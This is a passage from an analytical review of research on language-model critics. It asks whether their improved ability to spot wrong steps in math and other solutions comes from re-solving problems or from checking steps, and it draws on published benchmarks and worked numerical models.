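On the two harder sources, the trained critic rejects more correct solutions than it did before training. Being more inclined to find fault can't explain most of the gain, because rejecting more solutions doesn't help a critic identify the wrong step.

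The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither team measured how well its models solved problems before and after the training, which could have improved solving too in either case. Yang and colleagues' small model learned from thousands of pages of worked mathematics written by a model ten times its size, and the reward in the second stage would have favored re-solving if that helped find errors. ThinkPRM's 1,000 examples are less likely to have taught its models much new mathematics, but could have taught the models to use what they already knew.

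One comparison in Yang and colleagues' results partly separates the ability to solve problems from the ability to find errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which the Qwen team trained specifically for mathematics, scored 20.0 as a critic, while the general 7-billion-parameter version scored 34.1. The 72-billion-parameter math model also scored lower than its general counterpart, 47.9 against 54.6. If critics worked mainly by solving the problem, the math versions should have scored higher. However, they may have scored lower because specialized models are often poor at following unfamiliar instructions.

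### What the trained critic wrote

Yang and colleagues print two outputs from the trained critic that show how hard it is to distinguish checking steps from re-solving the problem. One problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If x is the first integer, the sum is 4x + 12. The candidate solution sets this sum equal to y² and follows with the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model repeated this claim and approved it. The trained critic set y = 2k, found that x = k² − 3, and rejected the step because y only has to be even.

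The candidate's claim is true, although Yang and colleagues present the critic's rejection of it as a success. Since x is even, k must be odd, so 2(k − 1) and 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. The step may still deserve rejection because the candidate never gives this argument. But the critic's reason was bad because it ignored a condition that appears in the problem and not in the step. Step checking is prone to this kind of mistake, and a score based on the step number can't reveal it.

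In the other case, the candidate concludes that 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The critic worked out the correct remainder, 1, while checking the third step and again at the fourth, which it rejected for giving the wrong remainder. It had approved the third step, although that step falsely claims that 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ leaves the same remainder as 2ⁿ⁺². At n = 0 the remainders are 2 and 4. So a critic trained to go step by step still solved the problem, at least when the solution took one line, and it missed a false rule that trying n = 0 would have exposed.

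In the same study, a reasoning critic solved problems much more openly. Yang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to stop at the first wrong step and not to give the final answer, but it often continued to the end and produced the correct answer. They had to report its results separately when they tested whether critiques helped other models fix their solutions, because its critiques gave away the answers. As in the razors example, though, the critic may have found the wrong step before it worked out the answer.

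### Judging each step only against its premises

A critic that sees only a small part of the solution has much less chance to re-solve the problem and compare. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method. A model first lists each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The model then checks each step on its own for mathematical mistakes, and checks its logic using only the premises. An algorithm then follows the links between steps and marks any step that is sound in itself but rests on a faulty one, such as a step that correctly doubles a wrong value of x.

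Judging each step against only its premises, rather than everything before it, raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method depends on finding nearly all of the premises, because a sound step can look unjustified if one is missing. GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of them, depending on the source of the problems, and Llama 3.1 70B found about 97%.

Part of the gain may come from the algorithm working out which errors a step inherits, which the ordinary method leaves to the model. The study also used ordinary models from 2024 to judge an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions to school and competition problems. Even so, the result is good evidence that models can find errors without comparing final answers, and that seeing less of the solution can help them. Reasoning critics might get a similar benefit when they pick out the lines a step depends on and work through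 them, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test that.

### Failures on tasks that are easy to check

In 2024, models often did poorly on tasks that a few lines of code can check, although they should do well on them if checking is much easier than solving. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four such tasks. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, the player colors the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised.

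Stechly and colleagues doubt that the asymmetry applies to language models. They argue that it concerns how much computation a problem requires, which should matter little to a model that mostly retrieves patterns from its training data. The table shows, in percent, how often GPT-4 solved each task on its first attempt and how it judged proposed solutions.

| Task | Solved | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
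|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 79 | 90 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 4 | 93 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 85 | 81 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 3 | 99 |

When GPT-4 judged graph colorings, it rejected almost all of them and was right 72% of the time, less often than if it had rejected every one (76%). When it used its own critiques to revise its colorings, the share of problems it solved fell from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 was trying to check the colorings link by link, but its critiques cited links that did not exist and often missed the real conflict.

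In the Game of 24, by contrast, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 100 puzzles but correctly judged 87% of proposed expressions. The solving test used harder puzzles, but checking an expression takes the same few calculations however hard the puzzle is. Re-solving can't explain this result, because GPT-4 rarely had a solution of its own and a puzzle can have several correct ones. An ordinary model could therefore check work that it mostly could not produce, as long as each check was short and the model read the problem correctly.

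GPT-4 did not reason at length. Writing out every link in turn would avoid many of the mistakes in graph coloring, and reasoning models tend to do this, so they would probably do much better. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps in olympiad proofs, which also suggests that strong reasoning critics don't share GPT-4's tendency to reject valid work.

Weaker reasoning critics instead tend to accept wrong steps. Seed-OSS-36B, an open reasoning model that ByteDance released in 2025, accepted 97% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify but caught only 37% of the wrong ones. In one proof that Pandit and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap. A critic can spot this error without solving the olympiad problem. Long reasoning therefore does not by itself make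 a model a careful step checker.

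## What each view predicts and how the share can be measured

Most results so far fit either view, partly because neither comes with numerical predictions. The re-solving view is simple enough that some can be derived. If a critic only re-solved the problem, its error rates would follow from how often it solves the problem.

### A critic that only re-solves

Suppose a critic works out its own answer and accepts the candidate's final answer if the two match. Let s be the probability that the critic's answer is correct. Let c be the shared-error rate, the probability that critic and generator reach the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

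When the candidate is correct, this critic accepts it only if its own answer is right. When the candidate is wrong, the critic accepts it only if it also fails and lands on the same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − s)c. So:

acceptance rate = s

detection rate = 1 − (1 − s)c

With s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the critic fails to solve most of the problems but still detects 88% of flawed solutions. It accepts 40% of correct ones.

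When the critic always fails to solve a problem, s is 0. It then rejects every correct solution, but with c = 0.2 it still detects 80% of the flawed ones, because two wrong answers usually differ. A high detection rate on unsolved problems is therefore evidence of step checking only if the critic also accepts most correct solutions. The average of the two rates is 40%, which is worse than guessing, and it exceeds 50% only when the critic solves more than one problem in six.

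The value of c depends on the subject and the pair of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' stored answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes.

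Wrong answers can also match when questions are open-ended. In *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), one model solved geometry problems in four formats, and pairs of wrong outputs matched 34% to 40% of the time. If wrong answers match 40% of the time (c = 0.4), a re-solver would detect only 60% of the flawed solutions to problems it always fails. Mistakes shared by several models are rarer, at least in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on none of 530 math problems and on 6 of 198 science questions, though two of those six cases were grading mistakes.

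Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the key, as a pure re-solver would. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had missed. Researchers could do the same calculation for any critic whose own answers are on record, then measure how far the critic's actual verdicts differ from the result.

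One pairing of verifier and generator in *Variation in Verification* fits pure re-solving poorly. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematics solutions from all their generators, and measured detection on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For a pure re-solver, a detection rate of 17% means that (1 − s)c is 0.83. Qwen2.5-72B would have to fail at least 83% of these problems and, when it failed, give Qwen3-32B's wrong answer at least 83% of the time, which is hard to believe.

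Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators' solutions contain contradictions or basic arithmetic errors, while strong generators make mistakes that are consistent with the rest of the solution. If so, the critic was responding to the text as well as the answer. But a weaker version of the re-solving view could still hold, in which the critic sometimes adopts the candidate's answer as its own. A critic with s = 0.4 and c = 0.2 that adopted the candidate's answer half the time would accept 70% of correct solutions and detect only 44% of flawed ones.

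### How step checking would differ

A hypothetical critic that never works out the answer catches a wrong step 60% of the time and objects to a sound step 2% of the time. Each solution has nine steps. In the flawed solutions, the fifth step is wrong and the later steps follow correctly from it. The table compares this critic with a pure re-solver that has c = 0.2. All the numbers are invented, and the rates are in percent.

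| Rate | Re-solver, problems it always solves | Re-solver, problems it always fails | Step checker, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| Detection | 100 | 80 | 66 |
| Location accuracy | 11 to 100 | 9 | 55 |

On the failed problems, the re-solver has the better detection rate, although it knows nothing about the candidate's steps. Acceptance and location accuracy reveal this ignorance, because the re-solver can only guess which of the nine steps is wrong. On problems it solves, it may do better by comparing its working with the candidate's, as in the cosine example.

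Solution length also affects the step checker's acceptance rate, but not the re-solver's. If the correct solutions had 18 steps, the step checker would accept only 70% of them, because it would have twice as many chances to object wrongly.

Real critics will be harder to tell apart, because hard problems tend to have steps that are hard to check, so a step checker would also do worse on problems it can't solve. A re-solver, meanwhile, may get the first six steps right before making a mistake. If the candidate solution went wrong at step 3, the re-solver would still find the error by comparing intermediate results, even though its own final answer is wrong. So if a critic locates errors accurately on problems it can't solve, it must be doing more than comparing final answers, but it may still be comparing partial solutions.

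All of this requires a measurement of s. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic verifiers, reports that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A pure re-solver with s = 0.61 and c = 0.05 would have about the same rates. This match is little evidence of re-solving, because some values of s and c will reproduce any pair of rates in which detection of wrong responses is at least as high as acceptance of correct ones.

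### Splitting a gain

The gain since 2024 is a difference between old and new critics, so the measurement has to apply to that difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old critic solves 50% of the problems. It finds 70% of the errors in solutions to the problems it solves and 30% of the errors in solutions to the rest. A new critic solves 80% of the problems, and it finds 85% of the errors where it solves the problem and 45% where it doesn't.

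Old critic: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50

New critic: 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77

If the old critic solved 80% of the problems but kept its rates of 70% on solved problems and 30% on unsolved ones, its total would rise by 12 points to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62. So 12 points of the 27-point gain go with solving more problems, and the other 15 come from judging better when solving status is held fixed.

The split is the same at either critic's rates only because both rates rose by the same amount. If the new critic had found 95% of the errors on solved problems, solving would account for 12 points at the old critic's rates and 15 at the new critic's. Studies that use this method need to say which rates they kept fixed, or average the two results.

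On these numbers, re-solving could account for as many as 24 of the 27 points, rather than just 12. The other 15 can't all be credited to step checking, because 0.8 × 15 = 12 of them come from problems the new critic can solve, where it may just be making better use of its own correct solution. There is plenty of room for that improvement, since the models that Sun and colleagues tested misjudged 14% to 37% of the questions they could solve. Only the remaining 3 points come from problems the new critic can't solve.

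It could also account for none of them, because the 12 points from solving more problems are only an association.

### Why the split is not yet causal

Difficulty affects both solving problems and finding errors. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Two critics each find 70% of the errors in the easy half and 30% in the hard half, whether or not they can solve the problem. The old critic solves only the easy half, while the new one also solves some hard problems, for a total of 80% of all problems. Both critics find 50% of the errors overall, so there is no gain in error-finding to explain.

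But the new critic's solved problems now include hard ones, so its location accuracy on solved problems drops to 55%. The arithmetic above then gives 12 points gained from solving more problems and 12 points lost from judging worse. Both figures result from sorting the problems by whether the critic solved them, since solving had no effect on either critic's judgments.

Another weakness is that a critic can fail the separate solving attempt and then solve the problem while judging, which may have affected Sun and colleagues' MATH results. The critic will then seem to have found the error by checking steps without solving the problem. Repeated solving attempts help, but a few are not enough. After eight failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, using the usual 95% limit. *Variation in Verification* uses 64 attempts per problem, and if all of them fail, the limit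 is just under 5%. An attempt can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so a critic can be counted as having solved the problem even though it has no sound solution to compare with.

The candidate solution also affects whether the critic can solve the problem. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) argues that checking a proposed answer, even a wrong one, draws a model's attention to conditions in the problem that it would otherwise have overlooked. If so, a critic may solve more problems while judging than it does alone. A persuasive wrong solution can have the opposite effect, which may have happened when Qwen2.5-72B read Qwen3-32B's work. Sun and colleagues also found that their models solved problems less well when judging. The relevant solving rate is therefore the one during judging, which a separate test may overestimate or underestimate.

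### Strictness can look like skill

A critic can also find more errors by becoming more willing to object. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this willingness "strictness" in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in thinking mode, to find the first wrong step in Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions. Prompting it to be more critical raised its location accuracy from 12.8% to 18.0%, while its acceptance rate fell from 94.0% to 78.6%.

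The usual score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, rose from 22.4 to 29.1, although their plain average fell from 53.4 to 48.3. The harmonic mean favors a stricter critic when location accuracy is the weaker rate. What the model could solve had not changed, so in the split above, an improvement like this would count as better judging at the same solving status.

Requiring the critic to name the exact step gives only partial protection, because a critic that weakly detects a mistake but doesn't report it will name the right step once it becomes stricter.

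The same researchers also made Qwen3-8B stricter or more lenient by changing its internal activations. They recorded the activations just before the model judged a step, and took the average difference between runs in which it then rejected a wrong step and runs in which it accepted one. Adding this difference while the model judged ProcessBench's MATH solutions cut the number of flawed solutions it passed as fully correct by up to a third. A similar adjustment in the lenient direction cut wrongful rejections by up to 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each adjustment improved one rate but worsened the other.

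One of their examples complicates the distinction between strictness and skill. The candidate had simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the unadjusted critic repeated this result and approved it. After the strict adjustment, the critic redid the sum and got x + 59. The adjustment is very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so the critic must already have been able to do the check. Reasoning training may likewise work partly by making a model more likely to carry out checks it could already do.

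A critic can also become stricter without catching more errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors however the recommendation was presented. But adding a longer account of the checks supposedly done raised the share of correct recommendations that the most affected model rejected from 58% to 96%. Long, detailed candidate solutions might make some math critics stricter in the same way, though the task wasn't mathematics and the two Claude models in the study barely changed.

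Models can differ a lot in strictness, even on problems they have solved. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to engineering problems, along with a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. The models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of the correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The study had no run with a neutral question, so it isn't clear how many of these rejections were due to the student's pressure.

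A standard correction comes from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models' decisions about when to act. For a critic, the measure of skill is

sensitivity = z(share of flawed solutions rejected) − z(share of correct solutions rejected)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one critic rejects 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of correct ones, and another rejects 80% and 25%. The second catches 20 points more of the flawed solutions, but sensitivity is about 1.5 for both, so the whole difference is strictness. The formula assumes that evidence of an error varies smoothly along a scale, which suits a critic weighing doubts better than one that only sees whether two answers match. It also covers only the verdict, and says nothing about location.

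### Designs that separate the two methods

Researchers can get better evidence than sorting problems provides by having a critic judge the same candidate many times and recording the answer, if any, that it reaches in each run. On a problem the critic solves about half the time, they can compare the verdicts from runs that reached the right answer with those from runs that didn't, knowing that the difficulty and the candidate are the same in both groups. This is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because runs that reach the right answer may also be better in other ways that affect the verdict.

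Repeated solving attempts also turn s from a yes or no into a rate for each problem, which allows a direct test of the re-solver's first prediction. The re-solver's acceptance rate for correct candidates should rise point for point with s, while a step checker's should rise only to the extent that easier problems have easier steps.

One experiment is to give the critic a solution in randomly chosen cases. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses a setup that allows this, in which the critic may or may not receive a reference solution and a marking scheme. A correct reference should help a re-solver most on problems it can't solve, and help a step checker much less. A wrong reference is a harsher test, because a critic that relies on comparison should start rejecting correct work. Both tests show how a critic uses a solution it is given, but the critic may not produce one on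 its own.

Prompts that force or forbid solving address that last point more directly. With Qwen2.5-72B, Zhou and colleagues tried a variant of their usual prompt that tells the critic to solve the problem first. *AgentV-RL* (2026) contains a prompt that tells the critic not to re-solve the problem unless it needs a single trivial derivation. That prompt also tells the critic to use the expected answer to find errors, so researchers would have to remove that line to isolate step checking. A bigger worry is that critics may not follow such instructions, which researchers can check only if they can read the critic's working.

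Withholding text from a critic is more reliable than telling it not to re-solve the problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes two experiments in which a critic judged one step at a time. In one it saw the whole solution, and in the other it saw only the step and the problem statement. The second setup gave the critic no final answer to compare with its own, unless the step was the last one, but it also hid the earlier lines the step depended on. A fair test would show only the step, those earlier lines, and the problem statement if the step needs it.

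Any of these changes may also alter strictness. A critic told to hunt for flaws in each step will probably object more often than one told to solve first, so a comparison of prompts should report both acceptance rates and location accuracy. Recording the reason for each objection also helps. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends checking whether a verifier found a concrete inconsistency and whether it left the candidate solution unchanged when it found none, because a verifier that merely writes another solution can overturn a correct answer.

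## How critics do on problems they cannot solve

Re-solving and step checking should differ most on problems the critic can't solve, where a pure re-solver rejects every correct solution and a step checker still accepts many. Few studies look at these problems separately, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary models.

### Five critics on questions they got wrong

The fullest comparison of solved and unsolved questions is mostly about finance. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions that financial professionals wrote for the study and 40 math and reasoning questions from an older test called MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three verdicts from human graders, who were told to mark it wrong if any part was wrong. The study leaves out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no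 clear verdict.

In one of the finance questions, a company leases phones for two years from April 1, 2023, and pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects the company's 2023 accounts. Accounting rules let a company spread the cost of cheap leased items evenly, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. An answer that recorded only the $3,000 paid in 2023 would contain no arithmetic mistake. A critic has to know the rule to reject that answer, and if it does, it can probably answer the question itself.

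The critics were five of the six models that had answered the questions. None of them is a reasoning model, though they could write out some reasoning before each verdict, and the study took the majority of five verdicts. Each critic judged the responses with no reference, with a self-generated reference and with a human-written one. The table shows how well its verdicts agreed with the human ones, measured by Cohen's kappa:

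κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Solved" means the critic had answered the question correctly itself. The figures come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

| Critic | Solved, no reference | Solved, own reference | Solved, human reference | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, own reference | Unsolved, human reference |
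|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five critics agreed with the graders much less on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The exception was Yi, whose drop from 0.23 to 0.18 is well within the margin of error. Its agreement was low even on questions it had answered correctly, so it had little room to fall. When Krumdick and colleagues repeated the test with reworded instructions, Yi's drop was larger, from 0.25 to 0.05.

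A critic that judged only by re-solving the problem would accept none of the correct responses to questions it had failed, so its kappa on those questions would be negative. But all five critics scored slightly above zero. The study counted a question as solved or unsolved from one attempt, however, so a critic may sometimes have solved an "unsolved" question while judging a response to it.

### How much of the fall comes from the mix of responses

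Kappa depends on how many of the responses are correct, and a question that defeats GPT-4o tends to defeat the other models too. The paper doesn't give the share of correct responses in each group, but its other figures allow an estimate. If a critic accepts about as many responses as are really correct, the share is roughly 1 − (1 − F1)/(1 − κ). With the human-written reference, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.86 on solved questions and 0.84 on unsolved ones:

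Solved: 1 − 0.14/0.41 = 0.66

Unsolved: 1 − 0.16/0.19 = 0.16

So about two-thirds of the responses were correct on the questions GPT-4o had solved, and only about one in six on the others.

A hypothetical critic accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it can answer the question. Its kappa is 0.43 when two-thirds of the responses are correct and 0.20 when one-sixth are, even though it judges equally well in both cases. That drop is most of the size of GPT-4o's, from 0.46 to 0.16. The share of correct responses explains less of the fall for Llama 3.3 70B. A critic with Llama's scores on solved questions would drop from 0.61 to roughly 0.35 if only that share changed, but Llama dropped to 0.13.

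A second test in the same study avoids this problem by showing the critic one correct and one wrong response to the same question and having it pick the correct one. The critic sees each pair in both orders, and if it picks a different response the second time, the result counts as a tie.

| Critic | Solved, no reference | Solved, own reference | Solved, human reference | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, own reference | Unsolved, human reference |
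|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Agreement still falls sharply on questions that critics fail to solve, so critics judge these less accurately. The pairs are better evidence of this than the single responses, although the paper's main finding rests on both.

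Critics' favoritism toward their own responses may account for part of the fall. The critics also judged their own responses, which are always correct on solved questions and always wrong on unsolved ones. A critic that favored its own work would look better on solved questions and worse on unsolved ones. On average, the critics accepted their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses.

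GPT-4o and Llama still did clearly better than chance on the unsolved pairs, scoring 0.30 and 0.39. A critic that compared the responses with its own wrong answer would at best gain no useful information, and would choose the wrong response whenever that response made the same mistake. So these two critics had some other way of telling good responses from bad. They may have checked the steps, but Krumdick and colleagues note that the two responses in a pair can differ greatly in quality, which makes some choices easy.

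### Handing a critic its own solution

Giving a critic a solution it wrote earlier tests more directly whether it re-solves the problem. If it already solves each question and compares its solution with the one it is checking, the earlier solution should help it little.

All five critics did better on the pairs when given their own correct solution as a reference. GPT-4o and Llama gained only 0.08 and 0.07, which fits the idea that they were already doing something similar without it. Phi-4 and Yi gained 0.21 and 0.22, so without the reference they can't have been fully using what they could work out.

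When GPT-4o's own solution was wrong, giving it that solution as the reference lowered its score from 0.30 to 0.16. Its unaided judgments must therefore have relied partly on something better than that solution, perhaps a check of the steps or a better attempt at the problem. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.1, however. The test was also harsh, because the instructions told GPT-4o that the reference was always correct, and it might otherwise have doubted the solution.

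The human-written references raised GPT-4o's agreement with the graders on single responses to unsolved questions from 0.16 to 0.81. Both conditions used the same responses, so a difference in the mix of responses can't explain the gain. Over all questions, even Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the graders better with these references (0.63) than GPT-4o did without them (0.47). The critics evidently lacked the content of a correct solution, rather than the ability to compare two texts. But the references contained full explanations as well as answers, so a step checker that didn't know the leasing rule would also have judged the phone question much better after reading one.

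### Acceptance and detection on harder problems

Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often their 15 models solved them, rather than by whether the particular critic had. They divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty and measured acceptance and detection in each. As problems got harder, ordinary critics accepted a smaller share of correct solutions in all three subjects and every model family, but detection showed no clear trend. The acceptance rate also varied much more between problems in the hardest group.

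A pure re-solver would produce nearly the same pattern. With a shared-error rate of 0.2, if its solving rate fell from 90% to 20%, its acceptance rate would also fall from 90% to 20%, but its detection rate would fall only from 98% to 84%. Other differences between easy and hard problems could easily hide such a small decline in detection.

Easy and hard problems differ in who wrote the flawed solutions. Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so most of the flawed solutions there come from weak generators, whose mistakes are easier to catch. This should raise detection on easy problems, but ordinary critics did not detect flawed solutions more often there. They may have become stricter as problems got harder, which would keep detection up while acceptance fell.

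The re-solver's formula is less accurate for particular models. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally accurate as critics on hard mathematics problems, although Qwen3-32B solved far more of them. At a shared-error rate of 0.2, pure re-solvers with these two models' solving rates would differ by 12 points in balanced accuracy, and by slightly more at a higher shared-error rate.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning critics, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Acceptance again fell on harder problems, but detection also fell, in all three subjects. This is the study's only evidence on how difficulty affects reasoning critics, and it is consistent with both re-solving and step checking. A re-solver's formula predicts the fall in detection, since a critic that fails more often will more often share the generator's wrong answer, but a step checker would also miss more errors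 on hard problems. The size of the fall could help distinguish the two, because a pure re-solver's detection can't drop by more than the shared-error rate.

Zhou and colleagues' scoring rule may also have contributed. They counted a case as half an acceptance and half a rejection when the critic gave no usable verdict, for instance because it ran out of space. If a reasoning critic runs out of space more often on hard problems, this rule pulls both of its rates toward 50%. Small reasoning models often failed this way in Khalifa and colleagues' tests, so the effect could be large.

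### Why some critics do worse than guessing

The re-solver's formula offers a test of Zhou and colleagues' "solve-and-match" explanation for the below-chance scores on hard logical reasoning problems. Suppose a question has k options and wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, so that c = 1/(k − 1). The balanced accuracy falls below 50% when s < (1 − s)c, which works out to

s < 1/k

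A pure re-solver is therefore worse than chance at judging exactly when it is worse than chance at solving. The models solve the study's hard problems 10% to 30% of the time, which is below chance for a three-option question (33%) but at or above chance for a ten-option question (10%). A re-solver that solves 20% of problems would have a balanced accuracy of 40% with three options and 56% with ten. Critics indeed fell below 50% on the logical reasoning problems, some of which have three options, but not on the knowledge questions, which have up to ten.

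The fit is worse with realistic shared errors. On Kim and colleagues' mostly ten-option questions, c was 0.42, nearly four times what it would be if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options. With that value, the same re-solver would have a balanced accuracy of 43% on ten-option questions, also below chance. The critics in Zhou and colleagues' study did better than that on hard knowledge questions, so they probably weren't relying on answer matching alone. This comparison is only rough, because the value of c comes from other models and questions.

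### Judging one's own mistakes

A model's own wrong solutions also come from problems it couldn't solve, at least on the first attempt. Mistakes in them should be especially hard to detect for a critic that works by re-solving. Suppose a model retries the problems it got wrong, solves 20% of them, and repeats its earlier wrong answer on 60% of the rest. If it judged its own solutions by re-solving, it would detect 52% of the mistakes. If it judged another model's wrong solutions, solved 60% of those problems, and gave the same wrong answer as the other model on 20% of the rest, it would detect 92%.

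Lu and colleagues compared how critics judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families, using 37 models and nine sets of problems, from grade-school math to Sudoku and science questions. Models that were better at solving accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

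This fits re-solving, but it could have a simpler explanation. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, and those it still makes are on harder problems. The errors in its own wrong solutions are therefore harder to find than those in a weak model's. This affects solutions from other model families less, because they don't become harder to judge as the critic improves.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this objection in a different field, questions about medical images. Its statistical model accounts for differences in how lenient critics are and in how easy each generator's mistakes are to accept. Even so, all six critics accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a critic that accepts another model's wrong answer half the time would accept a comparable one of its own 70% to 90% of the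 time.

Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the shared errors, although a step checker with the same blind spots would make them too.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much a critic helps in practice, using verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If 60% of a generator's solutions are correct, and a critic accepts 90% of those and 50% of the wrong ones, 73% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 13 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families.

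The most relevant comparison for reasoning critics is between Qwen models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and reason. This training raised solving accuracy by 8 points in the Qwen2.5 family and by 35 points in Qwen3. It also made the models better critics of other families' solutions, with the largest improvement in Qwen3. But the models accepted more of their own wrong solutions than before and gained less from judging their own work.

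If the training had mainly taught a general skill at checking steps, one might expect it to help with the models' own mistakes too. On the re-solving view, better solving helps a critic find other models' mistakes but does little on problems it still gets wrong. This is some of the better evidence that re-solving contributes to the gain from reasoning, but it isn't decisive, because the trained models' remaining mistakes are again the harder ones. The training also taught Qwen3 models to check their work as they solve, and a second check rarely finds mistakes that the first one missed.

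The results by task give some support to the other view. Relative to how well models solved the tasks, critics were most accurate on Sudoku, two sets of math problems and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A 3SAT puzzle can have many valid solutions, so a critic that rejected every solution different from its own would often be wrong. Testing the proposed values against each condition works better. Critics did relatively worse on knowledge questions, where, as with the leasing rule, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

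Sun and colleagues found the same difference between math and knowledge questions. Their reasoning model was no better than an ordinary model at judging the knowledge questions it had failed, but it judged MATH problems equally well whether or not it had solved them. Mathematics may offer more opportunities to check individual steps than finance or medicine does. If so, the sharp falls that Krumdick and colleagues found would overstate how much worse a math critic does when it can't solve the problem.

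### The missing result on locating errors

None of these studies tested whether critics could find the first wrong step, although on problems the critics cannot solve, that test would separate the two methods better than verdicts do.

A search found no reliable 2026 study that reports a reasoning critic's accuracy at locating errors separately for problems it could and couldn't solve. The closest is Zhang, Fu and Jin's comparison of GPT-5's performance on ProcessBench problems it had and hadn't solved, but the comparison's scoring was probably faulty. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* reports location accuracy and acceptance separately on three parts of ProcessBench, but doesn't split either by whether the critic could solve the problem.

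*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests critics on records of AI agents using tools. Its results suggest that finding the first error could follow a different pattern from the verdicts studied so far. Gemini 3 Flash Preview labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that one early mistake causes many later ones, which are easier to recognize. A critic that can't solve the problem might still notice the later mistakes but lose most of its accuracy on the first.

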